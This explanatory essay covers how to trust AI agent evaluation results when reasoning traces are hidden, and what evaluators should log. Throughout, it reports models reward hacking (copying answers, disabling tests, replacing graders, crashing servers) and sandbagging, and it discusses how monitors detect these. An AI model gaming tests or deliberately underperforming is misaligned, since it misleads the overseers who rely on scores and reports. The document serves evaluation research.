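# Trusting AI evaluation results without full reasoning traces, and deciding what to log

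## What an evaluation records

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes, independent research groups and customers run their own. The older kind of evaluation was a list of questions with known answers, scored as a percentage. Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that work toward a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. An agent's attempt at a task is called a run, and it can last for thousands of steps.

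People rely on evaluation results when they decide whether to release, fund or deploy a system. Many of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of marking them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that most agent benchmarks report only whether each run passed or failed. The software that runs the test can also record the commands the agent issued, the files it opened, and in some cases the text the model generated before each action. Evaluations vary a great deal in how much of this the evaluators store and how much the model's developer lets them see.

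### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation has four main parts. The benchmark supplies the tasks and their solutions. The language model generates text. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and loop that turn the model into an agent. The harness is the software that runs the evaluation, which includes hosting the agent's environment, keeping records and applying the grading. Kirgis and colleagues add that these parts overlap in practice, since many benchmarks come with their own scaffold and some model providers build tool calling into their interfaces.

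Suppose an agent's task in a benchmark is to fix a bug in a small software library for handling dates. The library rejects 29 February in leap years. Whoever packaged the task left the reference solution, the designers' own correct repair, in a folder that the agent can read.

The run starts with the inputs, everything the agent receives before it acts. The benchmark supplies the faulty code and the instruction, "Repair the leap-year bug and do not edit the tests." The scaffold supplies descriptions of two tools, a command line and a file editor, and a limit of 50 steps. The company that provides the model may add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before everything else. The harness starts the agent's virtual computer and records the settings, including the model version. Because the inputs come from several places, it can be hard to reconstruct later exactly what text the agent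 received.

Then the execution loop begins. At each step the model generates some reasoning, sometimes a short message, and usually a tool call. The scaffold carries out the call and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. In the invented run, the agent lists the files at step 1, opens the faulty function at step 2 and runs the visible tests at step 3. One test fails. At step 4 it searches the whole disk for the function's name and finds the stray reference solution. It opens that file at step 5, copies the corrected lines into the library at step 6 and runs the tests again at step 7, and they pass. The reasoning, messages and tool calls come from the model. The file listings and test results come from the environment that the benchmark defines, although the scaffold may shorten or reformat them before they reach the model.

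At step 8 the agent submits the repaired library with the message "I corrected the leap-year check." (A loop can also end because the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.) The harness passes the submission to a grader, in this case a set of hidden tests written by the benchmark's designers. Other graders compare the submission with a stored answer or use a language model to judge it. The submission passes the hidden tests, and the harness records a score of 1. Graders also make mistakes, for example when a matching rule is too strict or a judge model gives different verdicts on the same work, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision.

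The log is everything the harness keeps about a run: the settings, the state of the environment, the grading and the transcript. The transcript is the step-by-step record of the run. It includes the action record, which consists of the tool calls and the environment's responses, and the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model generates before an answer or action.

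DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a programmers' guide from the Chinese AI company, includes a sample transcript in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The first step contains reasoning that the date is needed first, a message telling the user this, and a tool call that returns 19 April 2026. The second contains reasoning that tomorrow is 20 April, an empty message, and a tool call requesting that day's forecast. The third contains a little more reasoning and the answer for the user, but no tool call, so the loop ends. Without the reasoning traces, the second step would show only a forecast request with a date, and a reader would have to infer where the date came from. That is easy in this example but much harder after several hundred steps of programming.

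### Five levels of record

Evaluators differ in how much of a run they keep or receive. The table sorts records into five levels, each including everything in the levels above it, and applies them to the invented run.

| Level of record | What it adds | What a reader finds about the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The grader's verdict | A 1, for a repaired bug |
| Final output | The work that the agent submitted | A short, correct repair and a message about the leap-year check |
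| Action record | Every tool call and what the environment returned | A search of the whole disk, the opening of the reference solution, and the same lines entered into the library |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened account of the reasoning trace, written by another model | Perhaps "Found an existing patch and applied it", perhaps only "Located and repaired the leap-year check" |
| Full reasoning trace | The complete, unsummarised text that preceded each action | For instance, "This looks like the official fix. Copying it is faster than working it out." |

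At the first two levels, the run is indistinguishable from one in which the agent worked out the repair itself. A reader could find that the submission matches the reference solution, but two competent programmers might well write the same three-line repair. The action record is much stronger evidence, because the agent copied the repair through tool calls. It still doesn't show whether the agent processed the file as the official answer or as an ordinary part of the project, such as a patch that a colleague had prepared and forgotten.

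A full trace may resolve this, as the invented sentence in the table would. It may also contain nothing relevant, since a model can open a file and copy from it without commenting on what the file is. If a summary doesn't mention the reference solution, the reader also cannot tell whether the trace never mentioned it or the summarising model left it out.

A model's activations are another kind of evidence, outside these levels. They are the large arrays of numbers that a language model computes at each of its layers as it generates text, and researchers can try to work out from them what information the model is using. To record them, an evaluator needs access to the running model itself, which for most leading systems only the developer has. Activations matter because a model can carry out some reasoning in them without any of it appearing in the trace, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues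 (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They also judged that techniques for interpreting a model's internals needed further breakthroughs before they could become reliable tools for overseeing agents.

### Behaviours that evaluators look for

Much of the interest in detailed records comes from a few behaviours that distort a result or make a good result misleading. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The invented run is one example, and a program that returns the expected answers for the tested dates without calculating anything would be another. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in an evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues reproduce a trace in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, concluded that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because performing too well would bring a penalty.

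Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is in a test. For example, a trace might contain the remark that a customer's name and address look made up. Korbak and colleagues note that such recognition can affect a model's behavior, which may then differ between the test and ordinary use. An unsanctioned action goes beyond what the instructions or the operator allowed, such as deleting another programmer's unfinished work while correctly fixing a bug.

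Detecting these behaviours requires recording different things. Unsanctioned actions and many reward hacks are things the agent did, so they tend to appear in the tool calls. Whether a wrong answer is sandbagging depends on why the model gave it, and the answer looks the same whether the model held back or could not do better. Evaluation awareness may not show in the actions at all.

### Measuring detection

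People can't read every transcript of a large evaluation, so evaluators often use a monitor, a model that reads a record and flags suspected misbehaviour. Two figures describe how well a monitor works. Suppose careful human reading of 100 runs has confirmed reward hacking in 10 and ruled it out in the other 90. The monitor flags 8 of the 10 runs with reward hacking and 9 of the 90 without it, for a total of 17.

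- Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags. Here it is 9 out of 90, or 10%.

In this example, the probability that a flagged run is a real case is 8 in 17. This probability is different from both figures, and it depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. If only 1 run in 100 were a real case, the same monitor would flag an average of 0.8 real cases and 9.9 innocent ones in every 100 runs, so only about 1 flag in 13 would be correct. An unflagged run is not certain to be innocent either, since 2 of the 83 unflagged runs in the original example are reward hacks.

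A monitor's recall and false-positive rate also apply only to the kind of record it read. Both may change if the same monitor receives the reasoning trace as well as the action record. Researchers can therefore measure what a reasoning trace adds to detection, provided they have an independent way of knowing which runs are the real cases.

### What providers return to users

An evaluator outside the company that built a model has only partial control over which of the five levels they use. Most people access the leading models through an interface that the provider hosts, and the provider decides what the interface returns.

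When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the raw reasoning hidden. ChatGPT users could see some details of the chain of thought, but not the original text. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training models on its reasoning work, and he objected that the policy hid key details of how the model had handled his prompts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed later. According to the Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary.

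By late 2026, withholding the raw trace had become normal among the large American providers. OpenAI states in its current guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, that it does not expose raw reasoning. Users receive a count of the reasoning tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes) and can request a summary. They can also obtain the reasoning in encrypted form, which a program sends back with its next request so that the model can continue from it. Google describes a similar arrangement for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, with a summary on request, a token count and encrypted "thought signatures". SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* also lists summaries and encrypted reasoning for Grok 4.7.

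Anthropic's terms are the most detailed. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model from the one the user called writes the summary. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but a user without the full trace cannot check this directly. On Claude 5 and later models, the interface also omits the summary unless the user asks for it. Without the summary, the response contains a reasoning block with an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The empty field means that the model reasoned but the text is hidden, while a response with no reasoning block can mean that the model skipped reasoning on a simple request. A harness that stores both as "no reasoning" can mislead someone who reads the log later.

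The encrypted copies can affect the run itself. From GPT-6.2 onward, if a scaffold rewrites an earlier tool result, perhaps to shorten it, OpenAI's interface removes the encrypted reasoning that came after that result, and the agent continues without it. OpenAI describes removing reasoning items as one of its safeguards against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. It provides a field in the response that helps users diagnose unintended removals. An evaluator who does not check that field could mistake the effects of lost reasoning for a weakness of the model.

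DeepSeek is an exception, because it returns the chain of thought as plain text in a field next to the answer. Evaluators can also get the raw reasoning from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions for returning the raw reasoning of the company's own open-weight models, although OpenAI does not offer this for the models it hosts. An evaluator who tests a DeepSeek model can therefore keep all five levels. One who tests GPT-6.2 Astra or a recent Claude model through the ordinary interface can keep four, or only three if nobody requested the summaries before the runs began.

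Outside evaluators thus usually work with partial records, which raises two questions. The first is what a reader may conclude from the existing record, whether that is a bare score or an action record with summaries. The second, which comes up before the evaluation starts, is which records a given conclusion needs. A longer record of the agent's behaviour does not always supply what is missing. Kirgis and colleagues note that the execution loop may be enough for studying what an agent can do, but that classifying a run as reward hacking also requires the full instructions and constraints. If the instruction in the invented run had ended with "You may use any file on this machine", the agent could have taken the same steps without breaking any rule.

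## What a score alone can and cannot show

The score of 1 in the invented leap-year run is accurate in that the submitted library passed the hidden tests. People who read benchmark results usually also want to know whether the agent can repair bugs, whether it would be useful in their own work, and whether they can safely give it access to their files. Kirgis and colleagues treat these questions as a chain of inferences. The step from score to capability holds if high-scoring agents have the skill and low-scoring agents lack it (internal validity). The step from capability to usefulness holds if the skill carries over from the benchmark to real work (external validity). The step from capability to safe deployment holds if the agent also avoids harmful or forbidden actions on the way to a correct result.

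Most of the evidence is about inferring a model's capability from its score. Evaluators who reviewed their transcripts have found some scores that were too high and others that were too low.

### Scores that are too high

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, used language models to look for cheating in its old transcripts. People then checked every successful case. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what the evaluators wanted a task to measure and how they built it, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that the score misleads people about the model's ability either way.

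On Cybench, a set of security exercises in which the agent must find a secret string, CAISI found three runs of GPT-5 and one of o3 that got the answer from solutions posted online. On SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real bugs from open-source software. Newer versions of the software contain the fixes, and o3 looked one up in two runs. o4-mini passed five tasks without a general repair, in one case by disabling the failing check. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a particular software vulnerability, several models instead overloaded the target server until it stopped responding.

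Such successes made up 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, 0.1% (newer code) and 0.2% (evaded tests) on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. Hamin and Edelman present these figures, which pool several models, as lower bounds. All five evaded tests on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks once each, so its own rate of evading tests was about 1%.

An agent may also find a SWE-bench answer without going online. A code repository stores the history of its changes, and users of the benchmark discovered that some agents were reading changes made after the date of the bug. CAISI searched for this too and found runs in which Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes, but none in which it had viewed the fix for its task. A reader needs the action record to tell these two cases apart.

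Some agents interfere with the grading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program instead retrieved the correct answer already computed by the scoring software, and disabled part of the timing. In another, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks, or roughly 30% of runs or more. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different.

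The scaffold can inflate a score even when the agent takes no shortcut. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 agent runs and used a language model to examine some of the logs. They found eight runs in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. They also found that a scaffold in the official repository of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, included real test examples in its instructions to the agent. By then they had already paid for the runs that used this scaffold, and they had to discard the results.

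The error therefore ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to most of the score. It also depends on whether the attempts succeed. CAISI saw many more failed attempts than successful ones. On Cybench, for example, agents often tried to guess the secret string but never got it right. A failed attempt may be evidence of how the model behaves, but it does not inflate the score.

### Scores that are too low

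A capable agent can fail because something in the test is broken. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. The obstacles may not have caused all of these failures, since agents often recover from errors and go on to succeed. Other evaluators have measured an obstacle's effect by removing it. Researchers at Transluce, a research laboratory, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard scaffold lacked, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

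Graders cause similar errors. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug on HCAST led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, overly strict numerical limits led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (*HAL*) now lists CORE-Bench as solved, after the team gave Opus 4.5 a better scaffold and corrected some of the grading by hand.

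Refusals are harder to interpret. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined transcripts from a cybersecurity evaluation, it found that some models had refused the task outright and others had stopped working on it without explanation. The benchmark scored both as failures. That is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would get from the model, but it is a serious mistake when assessing whether the model could carry out an attack, because someone might later find a way to stop it refusing.

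### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues also examined how much flaws in a single benchmark could distort its results. They chose τ-Bench Airline, which has 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, consults a database and must follow a written policy. They used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The usual measure on this benchmark is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts. It is stricter than an ordinary success rate, because a customer-service agent that is right four times out of five may still be unacceptable. The estimate is:

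pass^k = (1/T) × Σ [ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k) ]

Here T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs on task i, cᵢ is the number of those runs that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sum is over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on one task, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the task contributes 56/252, or about 0.22. Raising the success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33, but that shortcut overestimates the true value on average when the success rate is estimated from few runs.

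Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had faults in the database, tools or grading, such as a customer whose name did not match the records. When they excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 of the 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

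Much of this striking rise follows from how they looked for flaws. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, especially those on which the more capable agents did relatively badly, and used them to develop a rubric for the language models that judged the transcripts. In the rubric, they told the judges to ignore any run that the benchmark had marked as a success, so the search could find correct work that the benchmark failed but not incorrect work that it passed.

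The averages show how strong the selection was. If all 50 tasks average 20.8% and the 25 remaining tasks average 40.0%, the 25 excluded tasks must average 1.6%. Even if every agent had scored zero on the excluded tasks, removing them would have raised the average only to 41.6%. Removing sound tasks that were merely too hard would have raised the average just as much, so the size of the rise is not evidence that the excluded tasks were flawed.

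The evidence for that comes from reading the tasks, which Kirgis and colleagues did by hand. They later learned that a team at Amazon had already done a similar review and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. A very low success rate would also be expected if the answer key is wrong, because an agent that follows the policy correctly will fail. It is therefore fair to conclude that the original benchmark underestimated these agents on many tasks, but it is less clear that 40.0% is the right figure.

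Errors in the other direction are easy to find. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately without acting scores 38% on τ-Bench Airline, for any value of k. In some tasks the customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, so the correct result is an unchanged database, which is also what the do-nothing agent leaves. If both studies used the same grading, this agent would have beaten the average of the 13 real agents, 38% to 20.8%. Some of these tasks may well be among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues kept. The problem remains in the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to build better graders, counts 24 airline tasks there whose reference solution makes no change to the database.

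### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes evaluators can read every suspicious run and still not arrive at a single number. This happened when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model is likely to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR normally runs each task six times and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.

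GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested on its standard agent harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which it cheated.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
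| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Scoring the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with skills it did not use. Scoring them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but removes the most useful evidence. METR then had no data for several of the long tasks, which implies that every usable run on those tasks included a cheating attempt. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

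Without the transcripts, METR would not have known it had a choice to make. The grader passed both honest solutions and successful cheating, so from the scores alone METR would have arrived at the figure of more than 270 hours. A careful analyst might have distrusted that number, since METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks. But the analyst would not have known which runs to re-score, and so could not have produced the other two estimates. Even those depend on what the reviewers caught, because any cheating they missed still counts as a success.

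METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update about AI capabilities with "harder to measure" in its title (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Longer tasks help with the 16-hour ceiling, but they do not settle how to score a run in which the agent cheated.

### Usefulness and safety

A correct estimate of capability on a benchmark may still be a poor guide to real work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which the software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, often because the code was of poor quality or didn't follow the project's standards. A reader can find these problems from the submitted code alone.

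Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than ordinary work. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test of less tidy work from METR's November update, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. A test can also underestimate what a well-funded user could achieve if it gives agents a small token budget. On some cybersecurity tasks, agents keep improving as their budget grows to 50 million tokens.

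In the τ-Bench study, Kirgis and colleagues tried to predict one difference between the test and real use. Real customers will often press an agent to break company policy, but only some of the simulated ones do. On 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer was persistent, the researchers counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but an airline choosing between the two models would want to know about a difference that large.

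Scores are especially uninformative about the harm an agent does along the way. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. Agents can also do harm in runs that succeed. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis in which web agents violated the policy they were given in nearly 40% of successful tasks.

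Better grading can make the score reflect some of these harms. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks that checks for unauthorised changes as well as success. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a third-quarter plan, but two messages have that subject. Forwarding either one without asking counts as an unauthorised change, even if the agent picks the right one. The benchmark can detect this because sending an email leaves a record that a program can check.

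### When two runs have the same outcome

Some differences between runs do not affect the score. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. Its answers are identical to those of an agent that never considered deception, so a grader that sees only the answers must give both the same score. Stricter tests or more accurate answer keys would not help. If the difference matters for safety, evaluators need evidence other than the outcome.

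The real examples come from Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, a study that included tests of o3. One is the trace about deliberately failing physics questions. In the other, o3 considered underperforming on a test of its capabilities but then answered honestly, so the run looks normal without the reasoning trace. In both cases, the evidence was in the trace.

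The argument is strong for a single run but weaker for a series of tests. An evaluator could give the model the same physics questions twice, once with a warning that high scores will bring a penalty and once without. If the model did much worse with the warning, the scores alone would be good evidence of sandbagging. But the evaluator would have to think of the right comparison in advance, and the method would not detect a model that considers cheating under both conditions and never does it.

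How much a rejected thought matters is also debatable. People consider many things they would never do, and a model that considers deception and decides against it may be behaving as its developers hoped. Still, an evaluator would want to know why the model rejected it. A model that answered honestly because it expected to be caught might behave differently when nobody was checking.

### Objections to relying on logs

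One objection is that the remedy for bad scores is a better benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfectly built benchmark would avoid most of these problems, and designers have fixed many of them. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell after its designers closed two loopholes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes taking coding evaluations offline and rewriting ambiguous rules.

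Designers cannot foresee every shortcut. METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks resistant to cheating, and o3 still found ways to cheat. In January 2026 METR changed or removed dozens of tasks, generally because they were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to exploit. Five months later, GPT-5.6 Sol set its record for cheating on the revised set. Graders can also accept incomplete solutions. *Veritas* tested 133 variants of the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The official tests accepted 44 of them, including 10 that did not meet all of the task's requirements.

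Fixes can also have drawbacks. CAISI notes that blocking internet access prevents agents from looking up answers, but also from consulting documentation as a human professional would. Some designers therefore combine prevention with inspection. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps its test data out of the agent's reach and also has another model check every run for signs of gaming.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful because it predicts what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a change of setting. The agent in the leap-year run could copy the repair only because somebody had left it on the disk, and with a new bug it would have nothing to copy. Others object that outcomes are what matter in the real world, since finding an unexpected way to succeed is a kind of skill and employers rarely care how a bug was fixed. Kirgis and colleagues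 reply that this objection confuses evaluation with deployment.

The objection has merit where the shortcut would also be available in real use. An agent that finds an existing patch on the internet and applies it has done what many good programmers do. Whether this makes the score misleading depends on what the evaluators claim to measure, and a reader can't judge that without knowing whether the agent found the patch or wrote its own.

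A more practical objection is that the language models that read the logs also make mistakes. Using them costs money and still leaves the question of whether their results can be trusted. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs.

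Their own results show substantial errors. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 τ-Bench tasks as flawed, and the human reviewers agreed with only 23 of those. METR searched for reward hacking in a set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways, one using a monitor and the other using unusually high scores. Together the searches found five cases, but only two of them appeared in both. METR and CAISI both have people confirm what the models flag. Those reviewers can also make mistakes, but they can return to a stored transcript and correct them, which nobody can do with only a score.

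### Claims that a score can support

A score is enough when the claim is about the outcome. It can show that a particular model and scaffold passed 60% of a given set of tasks under a given grader. A company can also use scores to check whether an update has broken something, as long as it keeps everything else the same. If the people who use the work will judge it by the same test as the benchmark, the score may be all they need.

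A score can also help set an upper limit on what a model can do. In 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It considered the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor, partly because of this estimate and partly because its design and training had not changed in ways that mattered for risk. Undetected cheating would have made the estimate too high, so it would not have undermined that judgement. Sandbagging, refusals or missing tools would have made the estimate too low, so a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators have good reason to rule those out.

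A bad outcome can be enough to show that a danger exists. If an agent deletes a customer's database during a test, and the grader confirms this by checking the database afterwards, evaluators don't need a transcript to know that the agent can do it. A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety, because harm may have occurred that the grader didn't check for.

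## How much reasoning traces improve detection

Evaluators can have a monitor read the rest of the record to learn how a score was produced. The action record may be enough, as it was for finding the copied repair in the leap-year run. Whether the reasoning trace is also worth obtaining depends on how many more real cases the monitor catches with it and how many more innocent runs it flags.

To measure how much reasoning traces improve detection, researchers give a monitor the same runs several times, each time with different parts of the record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes three versions of the monitor. An action-only monitor receives the task, the agent's outputs, its tool calls and their results. A reasoning-only monitor receives the task and the reasoning trace. A full-context monitor receives all of these. The researchers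 know from another source which runs contain the misbehaviour, so they can calculate each version's recall and false-positive rate.

Recall alone would be misleading, because a monitor that flags every run catches every real case. One solution is to compare recall at the same false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent runs a monitor flags. Many monitors give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, so researchers can set each monitor's threshold for flagging a run to produce that rate.

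METR tried this on a small scale in January 2026. It gave agents an ordinary main task, such as looking up an election result on Wikipedia, and a side task to complete without attracting attention. There were six main tasks and nine side tasks. The monitors received the main task and the transcript, but not the side-task instruction. METR set the thresholds so that monitors flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only the main task.

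When the agent was GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the monitors caught an average of 52% of the completed side tasks without seeing its reasoning and 80% with the raw reasoning. They caught more partly because an agent can do some side tasks almost entirely in its reasoning. If the task is to count the odd numbers in a list, the action record may contain only the answer.

Seeing the agent's reasoning helped the monitors much less when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. The monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, which left little room for improvement. These numbers are preliminary because METR used few tasks and made little effort to get the best performance from the agents or the monitors.

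In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor was far more effective at finding reward hacking in coding tasks when it read a model's chain of thought than when it had only the actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it was checking. This is encouraging for evaluators, who may have to use older models to check new ones.

### OpenAI's monitorability suite

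OpenAI's later paper, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), introduces a much broader set of 13 evaluations, which are of three types and together contain 24 test environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The property may be a kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or reward hacking, or something harmless, such as whether the agent relied on a hint.

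Outcome-property tests are closest to the experiment described above. Researchers choose something they can measure reliably in the agent's output, such as whether it cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

In process tests, the model solves a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. Human experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

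In intervention tests, the researchers change the model's input and compare its behaviour with and without the change. For example, they might add a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model then gives that answer much more often, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor has to detect this influence.

OpenAI needed a single score for all three types. It uses a metric called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study that applies the same metric, defines as the product of sensitivity and specificity. In the terms used here:

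g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

The monitor from the earlier example flagged 8 of 10 reward hacks and 9 of 90 innocent runs. Its recall is 0.8 and its false-positive rate is 0.1, so its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody can tell from a single run whether the hint caused the answer. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 20% of runs without the hint and in 80% of runs with it. Some of the B answers in the second group would have occurred anyway. The difference between the groups is 60 percentage points, and 60 divided by 80 is 0.75, so the hint caused at least three-quarters of the B answers in the group that received it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for crediting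 the monitor in this situation:

credited recall = min(share of these answers flagged ÷ minimum share caused by the hint, 1)

If the monitor attributes 60% of the B answers to the hint, its credited recall is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. If it attributes 75% or more to the hint, its credited recall is 1.

This rule is far too generous when the hint has little effect. If the hint raises the share of B answers from 50% to 52%, a monitor can earn full credit by flagging only 4% of the B answers. Chance makes the problem worse. OpenAI ran each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and originally kept every question on which the intervention appeared to have any effect (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). With so few runs, an intervention that does nothing will appear to have an effect about half the time.

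The error changed one of OpenAI's results. In a test of sandbagging, monitorability seemed to fall late in a model's training, which could have meant that the model was learning to hide its sandbagging. Guan and colleagues concluded that the model was not sandbagging on many of the questions. OpenAI now uses 60% of the runs to decide whether to keep a question and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under this rule, fewer than 10% of questions qualify late in training, and OpenAI considers the score there too unreliable to report.

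### Results for actions and reasoning

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitoring the chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs. OpenAI's announcement presents the scores in charts and gives no average, so there is no single percentage to compare with METR's. Nine months later, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Sol again did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it could see only actions, even though Astra's reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's.

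These averages may overstate how much reasoning traces help someone who evaluates agents. Only some of the environments give the model tools. In the others, an action-only monitor sees little more than the final answer, and if that answer is a number, the monitor could hardly tell which theorem the model had used. An agent that edits files and runs commands for an hour leaves much more evidence in its actions. Many of the tests also measure how well a monitor detects what influenced an answer rather than misbehaviour, so a high average does not show that a monitor would catch the same share of reward hacks.

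Results also vary between tests. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user.

A reasoning trace can also lead a monitor to flag a run whose finished work contains no cheating. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on coding tasks designed to be impossible without cheating, it found that the monitor had wrongly flagged some traces in which the model tried a hack and then removed it. Such a flag is a false alarm if evaluators want to know whether the score is valid, but perhaps not if they want to know what the model is inclined to try.

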